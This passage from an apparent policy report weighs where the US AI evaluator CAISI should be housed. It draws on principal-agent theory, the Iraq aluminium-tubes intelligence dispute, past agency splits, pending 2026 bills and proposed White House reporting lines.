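Suppose a tester measures an AI model's danger at 0.7 and believes his boss puts it at 0.3. Even if nobody has threatened him, he has a reason to report 0.5, because he will look more competent to her than if he reports 0.7. That report makes her more confident in her own estimate, although it agrees with her partly because he adjusted it toward her opinion.

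A shorter line can therefore reduce candour. Within NIST, a scientist judges CAISI's testers and can look at how they did the work. If they worked directly for the adviser who decides on releases, that adviser would control their careers and also hold the opinion they might have to contradict, and they would see the adviser often enough to know that opinion. A President's science adviser faces much the same problem. A long chain does not remove it, since every superior has opinions, but it can separate the judge of the testers' work from the official with most at stake in the result.

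Prendergast showed that a boss's best policy is sometimes not to reward employees for performance, which can keep them honest but weakens their reason to work hard. Fixed civil-service salaries have a similar effect, but the threat of dismissal reverses it.

The argument is strongest where nobody learns the truth, which is only partly the case in AI testing. The testers' reassurance looks bad if officials release a model and criminals misuse it, but no one finds out whether a warning was right if officials hold the model back. A separate test by another body, such as the British institute, would let the boss compare a report with something other than her own opinion.

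Disagreement is not proof of honesty either. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* notes that subordinates may defy a superior to seem talented when only they know how good their information is. Block's (2001) *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* argues that the real problem lies in government, because a firm run by yes-men loses money and a ministry doesn't. Markets are often slower to expose mistakes than Block suggests, but his point applies to CAISI, which has no sales figures to show whether its advice was any good.

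### When a go-between helps

Officials in the middle of the chain have aims too. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a chain in which everyone may try to influence the final decision. If each person follows a fixed rule for what to pass on, intermediaries cannot improve the information that arrives, and their order makes no difference. The supplementary appendix (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) shows that making an intermediary more biased in the same direction never makes new outcomes possible. On these assumptions, moving CAISI's most industry-minded superior from third to second in the chain would not help CAISI, but replacing that superior with somebody less biased might.

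A sender may also write for the most sceptical superior. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* is a related model of getting a message past a series of intermediaries, and one of its two natural strategies is to persuade the least persuadable person in the chain. CAISI's staff might therefore design a report around the doubts of one Commerce official, even if the President's advisers have different questions.

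The results change when intermediaries act partly at random. Suppose the testers with a bias of 0.25, who could tell the adviser nothing directly, now report to a go-between, saying "low" for an AI model below 0.2 and "high" for one above it. The go-between always passes on "low" but changes one "high" in six to "low". The adviser knows this and responds to "high" with 0.6 and to "low" with 0.3, because a few dangerous models are now reported as "low" along with the safe ones. Testers with a model at exactly 0.2 want a restriction of 0.45, halfway between the two responses, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The adviser now gets some information because the go-between's occasional softening raises the response to "low", which makes cautious testers more willing to report it.

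A go-between with opinions might do this willingly. Suppose the go-between wants restrictions 0.15 lighter than the adviser does. On hearing "high", which covers models with an average danger of 0.6, the go-between wants a restriction of 0.45. That is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, so the go-between is equally willing to soften the rating or pass it on. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved more generally that, whatever the gap between expert and decision-maker, some self-interested mediator serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one. Ivanov (2014), in *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, gave a condition under which mediation helps even if direct talk conveys nothing.

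This is a weak argument for keeping a commercially minded secretary between the testers and the White House. Everyone in the example knows everyone else's bias exactly, and the go-between softens the right share of reports despite having no incentive to choose it. A go-between who wanted restrictions lighter by 0.25 would soften every "high", and the adviser would learn nothing. Ivanov showed that the right mediator exists, but a President doesn't choose a Commerce secretary to be that mediator.

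### The aluminium tubes

A dispute among American intelligence agencies before the Iraq war is a good test of these ideas, because investigators later reconstructed much of who told whom what. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

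The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, agreed in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, described the crucial question as largely technical, with facts that the agencies knew or could have found out. The dispute therefore resembles an argument about AI test results more closely than most intelligence failures do.

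The first problem was that the Energy experts' evidence did not reach some other analysts. In August 2001 the department published the dimensions of the tubes in Iraq's existing Nasser 81 rocket, which exactly matched those of the new tubes, including the wall thickness. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the new tubes a poor choice for rockets, partly because it thought the walls were too thick. Its two main rocket analysts later said that they had not received the Energy reports and did not know the Nasser's dimensions. The commission thought they should have looked harder. Their mistake made the CIA more confident.

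The dissent reached policymakers in a weakened form. A CIA assessment noted that "some" in the intelligence community preferred the rocket explanation, then added that the Army's "national experts" found it highly unlikely. Readers could not tell from "some" that the dissenters included the government's main nuclear experts. The CIA also told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' likely use. But it stressed that they all agreed the tubes could work in centrifuges, which was true but easier to establish than what the tubes were for.

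In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from its conclusion about the tubes. But Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence that the commission found flimsy, including a reported attempt to buy uranium in Africa. Afterwards, the CIA kept telling policymakers about the disagreement but described the rocket explanation as probably an Iraqi "cover story".

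The Energy analysts circulated their own assessment and took part in the meetings on the estimate, so Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* goes too far in concluding that they were "effectively shut out of the process". That description fits parts of the technical work better than the dispute as a whole. The Senate committee asked the CIA's centrifuge expert why his agency had not brought Energy into one analysis of the tubes.

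The loss of information between layers therefore explains some of what happened, mainly the missing reports and the vague "some", but not why the CIA gave the dissent so little weight once it arrived. Downs predicted that leaders would hear too much that confirmed their preconceptions, and in 2002 they did. He also predicted that what they heard would be too optimistic, but this time it was alarming. So the direction of the distortion depends on what the people at the top expect.

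Crawford and Sobel's model fits less well, because their sender knows the truth and deliberately blurs it. The commission's evidence suggests that the CIA's analysts believed what they wrote. In September 2002 an officer suggested that the agency obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser. The agency declined because it was already sure that the tubes were for centrifuges. Its role as a go-between did more damage than any deliberate vagueness, because it was describing the other side's case to policymakers while taking part in the dispute itself.

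Yes-men are harder to rule out. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts all denied that any had changed their judgments. But an employee in Prendergast's model becomes a yes-man without being pressured, as long as he can guess well what the boss thinks. The Energy analyst who attended the meetings on the estimate also denied any pressure, then conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A former senior intelligence officer said that the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". These two remarks, made after the event, cannot prove a motive, but they fit the department's decision to defend its experts on rocket tubes and give way on the larger question of reconstitution, which mattered far more to the White House.

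### Access or willingness to listen

While preparing his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove doubtful claims from the draft. By then intelligence officials had serious doubts about "Curveball", the source behind most of the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile biological-weapons plants. The Robb-Silberman commission found that these doubts never reached Powell. That was a failure of access, and a direct line from those officials to Powell might well have changed the speech.

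According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, Powell knew about the controversy over the tubes inside the government, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had briefed him on its disagreement with the CIA. He still made the tubes central to his case that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that other senior members of the administration spoke in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed, and later tried to discredit the dissenters' analysis. The institute had helped to make the dissent public, so it was not a neutral observer, but the Arms Control Association also wrote that officials played the dissent down.

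Unwillingness to listen therefore explains more of the tubes failure than lack of access does, but it would be unfair to blame all of it on bad faith. A policymaker who knew nothing about centrifuges would have seen the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army's rocket specialists on one side and two dissenting agencies on the other. Siding with the majority was a reasonable guess. Policymakers lacked a way to tell that the minority had the better evidence. The Energy experts might have shown them by comparing measurements of the old and new tubes at a meeting, if someone senior had wanted to hold one.

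A higher place on the organisation chart would have added little. The Department of Energy already had its own secretary in the Cabinet.

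## Choosing a department and avoiding its conflicts of interest

The Department of Energy had a seat in the Cabinet but did not win its argument about Iraq's aluminum tubes, so a department's rank is a poor guide to how well it would house an AI evaluator. Its other work is a better guide, because a department that gains from a particular test result has a reason to withhold the opposite one.

Most of these conflicts arise when a department promotes the AI industry, buys or uses the models, decides what to do about the findings, or could be embarrassed by them.

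Some conflicts of interest are easier to correct for than others. A department that promotes an industry consistently leans towards reassurance, so its rare warnings deserve extra attention. A department that uses the models wants to keep using them, and may want their dangerous abilities for itself. If it also decides on releases, it wants support for its past decisions, whether they were to release or to restrict. The wish to avoid embarrassment is the hardest to correct for, because it depends on what the secretary has recently promised.

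No department with much expertise can answer no to all four questions. The NSA understands cyberattacks partly because it spies through computer networks, and the Department of Energy understands nuclear weapons because it builds them. The questions still show which conflicts each host would bring.

| Possible host | Promotes the industry? | Buys or uses models? | Decides on findings? | Could findings embarrass it? |
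|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Yes | Not mainly | Yes, through export controls | Yes, over chip sales to China |
| Energy | Yes, through joint research | Yes, in its laboratories | No | Yes, over its partners' models |
| War, including the NSA | Not mainly | Yes, in operations | Yes, for cyber risks | Yes, over models in service |
| Homeland Security | No | Not mainly | Not yet | Yes, after an attack |
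| State | Yes, abroad | Not mainly | Rarely | Yes, during negotiations |

### Commerce

Commerce helps American companies sell their products abroad, and its export-control bureau stops some of those sales. These jobs conflict, and the conflict over AI chips became a scandal in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records showed Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

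CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, so its findings bear on whether those approvals were wise. If it reported that a Tencent or Alibaba model had become good at cyberattacks, Congress would ask the Secretary of Commerce who had approved the chips. The problem is still hypothetical, since none of the chips had shipped as of May and Nvidia says it has halted the shipments. But Lau and colleagues also report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The suspicion is unproven, but it affects anyone who works under him.

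Commerce also decides how to act on findings, as it did when it used export controls to take Mythos and Fable offline. It therefore has three of the four conflicts, and the case for keeping CAISI there rests mostly on NIST.

NIST has a reputation for neutrality because its main work is producing measurements that competing companies accept, it doesn't sell the things it measures, it has no regulatory power, and it routinely publishes its methods.

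That reputation has been damaged before. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator for encryption favoured by the NSA. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in the generator, and NIST told people to stop using it. NIST had relied on an expert agency that also wanted to break codes, and NIST's own interests had little to do with the failure.

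NIST also has some role in promoting AI. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the mission through its centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure. CAISI isn't one of those centers, but its acting head is also the director of NIST, who now has an AI programme whose success he will want to report.

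### Energy

Lawmakers in talks around the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. Energy has the best case of the three. A tester who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon needs to know whether the answer is right, and much of the knowledge needed to judge it is classified and held in Energy's laboratories. The laboratories also have scientists used to secret work and some of the world's largest computers.

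Energy's weakness is that the AI companies are its partners. It leads the Genesis Mission and, as Transformer noted, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If its evaluator found a partner's newest model dangerous, the department might have to delay its own research. Its laboratories also use models, so if the evaluator found a problem with one, people could ask why the laboratories had trusted it. But Energy has no general power to decide whether a commercial model goes on sale, so its evaluator would be under less pressure to justify such decisions.

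The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), would place AI testing in the Department of Energy. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

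The developer has to take part in the programme, but the bill doesn't make release depend on the results, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds. Energy would give the company a report and advise Congress on permanent rules, including whether to create a new agency. The senators' bill therefore addresses dependence on developers, which a transfer alone would not, without putting Energy in charge of releases.

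Their bill doesn't move anyone either. It doesn't mention CAISI, so the government would have one body in Commerce running voluntary tests and another in Energy running compulsory ones. That might be wasteful, but it would also give officials a second result to compare with the first.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action after that.

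### The Pentagon and the NSA

The NSA has classified networks and some of the government's best hackers, and it may know which attacks foreign services are planning. Someone who knows what real attackers find difficult can tell whether a model's success in a test matters. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing companies lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

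The Department of War also has the strongest reasons to want dangerous models. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A model that can break into a power company's network threatens American infrastructure, but it could also be used to attack another country's. When American agencies find a software flaw, they already have to weigh telling the maker against keeping the flaw secret so they can use it for spying. An evaluator in the NSA would face the same choice about a model's abilities, and the public would probably never learn what it decided.

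Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would nevertheless give the NSA the main role. They introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, Commerce would write the rules, and developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models for up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reported that developers could generally release a model only after adopting the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

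The NSA would then use models, test them and largely decide on their release, so nobody outside it would be well placed to ask whether a recommendation protected the public or an intelligence operation. Letting Commerce define which models are covered would help a little, but Commerce could not easily challenge a classified result. If the NSA takes this role, a second tester elsewhere becomes more useful, which is an argument against moving CAISI's staff into the NSA.

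### Homeland Security and State

The Department of Homeland Security has the fewest conflicts of interest. It doesn't promote AI companies, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, exists to help the owners of hospitals, water systems and power grids defend themselves. Those owners need to know what a new model can do. CISA would tend to overstate risks, since people would blame it for an attack it failed to predict but seldom for an unnecessary warning.

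CISA's weakness is its limited capacity. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that Gottheimer wanted Congress to check whether CISA had enough staff and money for its existing work, and that Senate appropriators were seeking more funding and protections for its staffing. Biological and chemical weapons also lie outside CISA's main expertise, though other parts of Homeland Security work on them.

The department may not stay independent of release decisions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, it could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch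 Bill* (2026). A department with this power would pay close attention to the findings of an evaluator it housed, but the evaluator would also be testing a system that its own secretary had just shut down.

State has the weakest case for housing CAISI. Its diplomats know how to deal with foreign governments and AI institutes, but CAISI can draw on that knowledge without moving there. State has little of the equipment or technical staff that testing requires. It would also have a reason to withhold a report on a Chinese model during talks with China, or to release one early to gain leverage.

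### Two agencies that were split

Congress has dealt before with a technical agency that had serious conflicts of interest. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and also license those plants. That conflict is well known, but the one in the commission's research is a closer parallel to CAISI. The commission's safety reviewers depended on experiments run by its reactor development division, whose chief, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor, the breeder.

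Scientists at the commission's own laboratories came to doubt that emergency cooling systems would work in ordinary reactors. Many of their doubts became public at hearings that began in 1972, where outside critics could cross-examine the scientists. The commission later tightened its cooling rules, and in 1973 its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division.

Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and weapons to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The safety staff got their own research office, and their superiors were no longer responsible for how many reactors the country built.

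Most of the regulators had worked for the old commission, and the split did not change their habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived. It also found that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and that the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Congress had removed a motive for ignoring warnings but had not ensured that they were passed on.

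Congress still let the Department of Energy judge the safety of its own weapons plants, and did not create an outside board to review them until 1988. In later decades, critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in new reactors has little reason to hurry. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An evaluator far from the AI industry could also have little reason to hurry, although delay would matter less if it could not stop a release.

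The other case is the Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Department of the Interior. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that employees in one of the Service's royalty offices had accepted gifts from the companies and socialised heavily with their staff. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill.

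A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the bureau split into three parts, for leasing, safety and revenue. He didn't need a new law. The revenue office separated in October 2010, and the leasing and safety bureaus split from each other a year later. After that, the head of offshore safety no longer had to meet leasing targets or bring in royalties.

The new safety bureau kept many of the old one's problems. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. Oil companies could still pay experienced engineers more than the government could. The safety and leasing bureaus also reported to the same assistant secretary, who could still overrule both in favor of more drilling. The presidential commission on the spill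 had recommended a more independent safety agency within Interior, led by a director with a fixed term, but Congress did not create one.

Both splits followed public scandals that also brought new rules, new leaders and more attention from Congress, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the new structure. The failures are more informative because they show that a formal split can be completed and still leave skills, pay and the flow of warnings much as they were.

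### Where in Commerce

Commerce already has the kind of separation that Salazar created. CAISI is in NIST, while export promotion and export controls belong to other parts of the department. Their reporting lines join only at the Secretary's office. Moving CAISI elsewhere in Commerce would therefore do little to reduce the department's conflicts, though it could change how much they affect CAISI.

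A center in NIST has a scientific manager between its testers and the Secretary, and it can share NIST's laboratories, lawyers and recruiters. The drawbacks are a longer reporting line and competition with the rest of NIST for the director's attention. The present arrangement also depends on a director willing to shield the testers from the Secretary, because one who wanted to please the Secretary would add a layer of management without protecting them.

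A separate bureau would have its own head and budget request, and would deal directly with the Secretary. Heads of the larger Commerce bureaus are usually under secretaries or assistant secretaries whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. That rank would help CAISI's head get into meetings. It would also make the job more political, and the job can sit empty for months while a nominee awaits confirmation. A body as small as CAISI would spend a larger share of its money on administration, and it could no longer rely on NIST's reputation when it approached a wary developer.

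A position directly under the Secretary would suit an adviser better than a tester, because it offers the shortest reporting line but the least protection from political pressure. The Secretary's political staff would see drafts early, and he could abolish the office as easily as he created it. Prendergast's model of yes-men fits this position best, because the testers would work for someone who has public views on AI and no laboratory to check their results against.

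If CAISI remains only a tester, NIST is the best of the three options. Extra duties would change that answer, and the two main House proposals differ over those duties.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* to get comments before introducing a bill (U.S. Congress, 2026). Section 102 would have the Secretary of Commerce establish CAISI and appoint its director. It mentions NIST as a body CAISI would collaborate with, not as its host.

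Transformer read this as moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce. That is the natural reading, but strictly the text leaves the choice to the Secretary. He could create a bureau, keep CAISI in his own office or put it back in NIST, and a later Secretary might be able to choose again.

The drafters had reason to want some distance between CAISI and NIST, because they gave CAISI work that NIST does not normally do. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and could suspend or revoke their licences. The auditors would check whether large developers followed their own published safety plans and whether those plans were adequate. CAISI would read the audits and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It could also charge the auditors and large developers fees.

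This would give CAISI a conflict of interest of its own. If it licensed an auditor who passed a dangerous model, a later CAISI test that revealed the danger would also reveal its poor choice of auditor. Developers might also become more guarded with CAISI. The draft bars governments from using information a company shares with CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity, but the company's lawyers may not be reassured when people in the same office are sending cases to the Attorney General.

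Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters also backed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to Transformer, a provision blocking state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats and nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The placement of CAISI does not seem to have been the obstacle.

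The sponsors then broke the draft into smaller bills. On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers safety plans, audits and incident reports. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's models, including their internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The Secretary would then make decisions based on evaluation findings far more often than he does through export controls, which would strengthen the case for an evaluator outside his department. By late November Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, Lau and colleagues reported.

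### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte put CAISI itself into a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which he introduced on 18 June. His original co-sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee. The idea predates the Trump administration's CAISI. In 2024 the same committee approved a bill with almost the same statement of purpose, but it referred to the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

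Under the 16 June draft of the 2026 bill, the Secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, "shall establish" the center in NIST. Its director would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials.

The lawmakers were less decided about where the center should sit in the future. The Secretary "may" study whether to move it to another Commerce Department agency or make it a separate agency within the department. He could decline to do the study, though Transformer described the clause as a call for one. If he did it, he would have 30 days to send it to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. He wouldn't have to consider any other department, though the lawmakers had privately discussed others, including War and State.

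A Secretary is an odd choice to judge whether his own department should house the center differently, because he has an interest in the answer. He can also avoid an awkward answer by skipping an optional study. Congress could instead ask the Government Accountability Office to compare all the departments, including Commerce.

H.R. 9363 would reduce Commerce's control over CAISI in one respect, by letting the director send assessments to two White House offices without going through the Secretary. The Great American AI Act draft contains the same clause. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment and the draft three years after, so Congress would soon have to reconsider where it had placed CAISI.

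The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 in June, after adopting a substitute text from Obernolte that the committee described as making "conforming and technical changes". Members also added duties, including one to follow AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The unanimous vote suggests that leaving CAISI in NIST is the easiest position for both parties to accept. It doesn't show that they think NIST is the best place for it, since they were voting on a whole bill and moving CAISI to another department would have started a different argument.

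Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Obernolte's bill would have to be reintroduced under a Democratic majority. It has a fair chance of that because it has Democratic support.

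### What a move would cost

CAISI's first problem would probably be losing staff. They joined a civilian science agency, and some would not want to work for the Pentagon or go through a longer security investigation. They could find well-paid work elsewhere. Replacing them would be slow, and H.R. 9363 as drafted allows only 15 experts on its special pay scale. Obernolte offered an amendment to let the center hire as many technical experts as its work requires, then withdrew it.

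The testing agreements are also at risk, because a developer that signed with CAISI at NIST could refuse to sign again with the NSA or ask for narrower terms. Renegotiation is possible, since CAISI's staff renegotiated the older agreements after the change of name and mission in 2025, but the developers were still dealing with the same bureau then.

Security clearances and secure rooms would cause further delay. Energy has its own clearance system for nuclear secrets, and a new host would have to either accept the staff's existing clearances or repeat the investigations. It would also have to approve the computers and rooms the staff use for classified work and companies' unreleased models. Neither House text contains a clause carrying over CAISI's present staff or agreements. That matters little if the center stays in NIST, but a transfer elsewhere would require such a clause.

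The earlier reorganizations took months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after President Ford signed the 1974 act, but it inherited an existing regulatory staff. Salazar's split of the minerals bureau took more than 16 months from his order to the last separation. CAISI may have 30 days or less to test a model before its release, so even a quick move could cause it to miss the chance to test several models.

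A transfer to the Pentagon would also cause problems in Congress. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and much of that oversight would shift to other committees. Lau and colleagues noted reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction. They would probably oppose a transfer for the same reason.

CAISI can get much of another department's expertise without moving there. In October 2026 it published advice on handling incidents with AI agents together with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Energy's weapons scientists could check CAISI's nuclear-related AI tests under a similar arrangement. Commerce would still have its conflicts of interest, but people from other departments would see results as they came in, which would make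 them harder to suppress.

Congress could also reduce the conflict of interest within CAISI by giving its advocacy for American companies abroad to trade officials. This would separate promotion from evaluation, much as Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974. CAISI could stay in its current department, and developers would not have to sign new agreements.

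## Placing the evaluator in the White House

Moving CAISI into the Executive Office of the President would remove the secretary who would stand between its testers and the President in any department. In October 2026 the administration began trying a partial version of this, in which CAISI stays in NIST but some of its senior staff report to White House officials.

### The October plan

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official gave an account more favorable to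 the department, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with him.

That would have been around April, when the White House reportedly pushed out Collin Burns. The withdrawn announcement and the halt to publication both came later, so if Lutnick did make the offer then, either the two men did not take it up or it did not work. "Coordination problems" could mean that Commerce was slow to share results, that CAISI announced things without warning anyone, or that Commerce and the White House gave CAISI conflicting orders. A shorter reporting line would help with the first two problems but could make the third worse.

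The Associated Press account published by ABC News in November describes a looser arrangement, an informal request that CAISI's officials report to one White House office. Kratsios and Cairncross run separate offices. The administration may have scaled the plan back, or the sources may have described different stages of it.

No official has confirmed the arrangement on the record. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISI. But one news organisation relied on serving officials and the other on former officials, and both heard that some of CAISI's people now had a reporting line to the White House. That makes a change in reporting lines likely, but it does not show that CAISI has moved. NIST still listed the center on its website in November, and the White House had announced no transfer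 by early December.

Even an informal line is a large change from 2025, when the Department of Commerce listed OSTP among several bodies with which CAISI would "coordinate" on evaluations. It also leaves CAISI's staff with too many superiors. Arvind Raman and Lutnick still control their jobs and money, while Kratsios and Cairncross may tell them what to work on. Kratsios has asked Congress for more resources for CAISI's testing, and Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing the results. Staff who received conflicting instructions would have no written rule for choosing between them.

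If the President put CAISI under Cairncross in writing, it would at least be clearer who is actually in charge, and members of Congress would know whom to question.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Eight days before the story about CAISI, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, whose role overlaps with CAISI's. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also reported.

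The Force has the Cabinet access that CAISI lacks. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, and names two outside participants, former AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. CAISI's new reporting line runs to Kratsios and Cairncross, but neither is among the Force's four leaders, so they may have to argue for their own access to it.

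Under its reported charter, the Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Under the charter, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a duty would give an evaluator information that companies now share only voluntarily.

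The report could settle who tests models, and Clayton, its main author, has an interest in the answer because he oversees the American intelligence agencies. Those agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post story cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael turned model safety into a national-security matter. He feared that secrecy and executive discretion would crowd out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Clayton, however, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has cited its approach to managing risk, and the Federal Reserve's, as examples for AI.

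On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The officials also repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Making such assessments is an evaluator's job. This one may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell from the reassurance alone how much testing supports it.

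### What closeness can buy

The best argument for the October plan is that it would help evaluators learn about decisions in time. Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices held the June talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. If three CAISI officials had worked for those two men, they would probably have known about the talks and could have brought test results. An evaluator has a month at most to examine a model, so learning about a decision even a week late is a serious problem.

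White House officials can also call other agencies to a meeting. CAISI can invite the NSA to join a working group, but an assistant to the President can ask the NSA's director for an explanation if the agency doesn't attend. Being in the White House might have helped CAISI in June 2026, when the White House published a national-security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI, as the Hindustan Times reported. If CAISI had taken part in the drafting, it could at least have objected to being left out.

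CAISI may not have to move to get this help. Kratsios could call the same meeting on its behalf if it stayed in NIST, and his willingness to do so matters more than where its staff work. Cairncross worked in the White House and still lost influence to Bessent.

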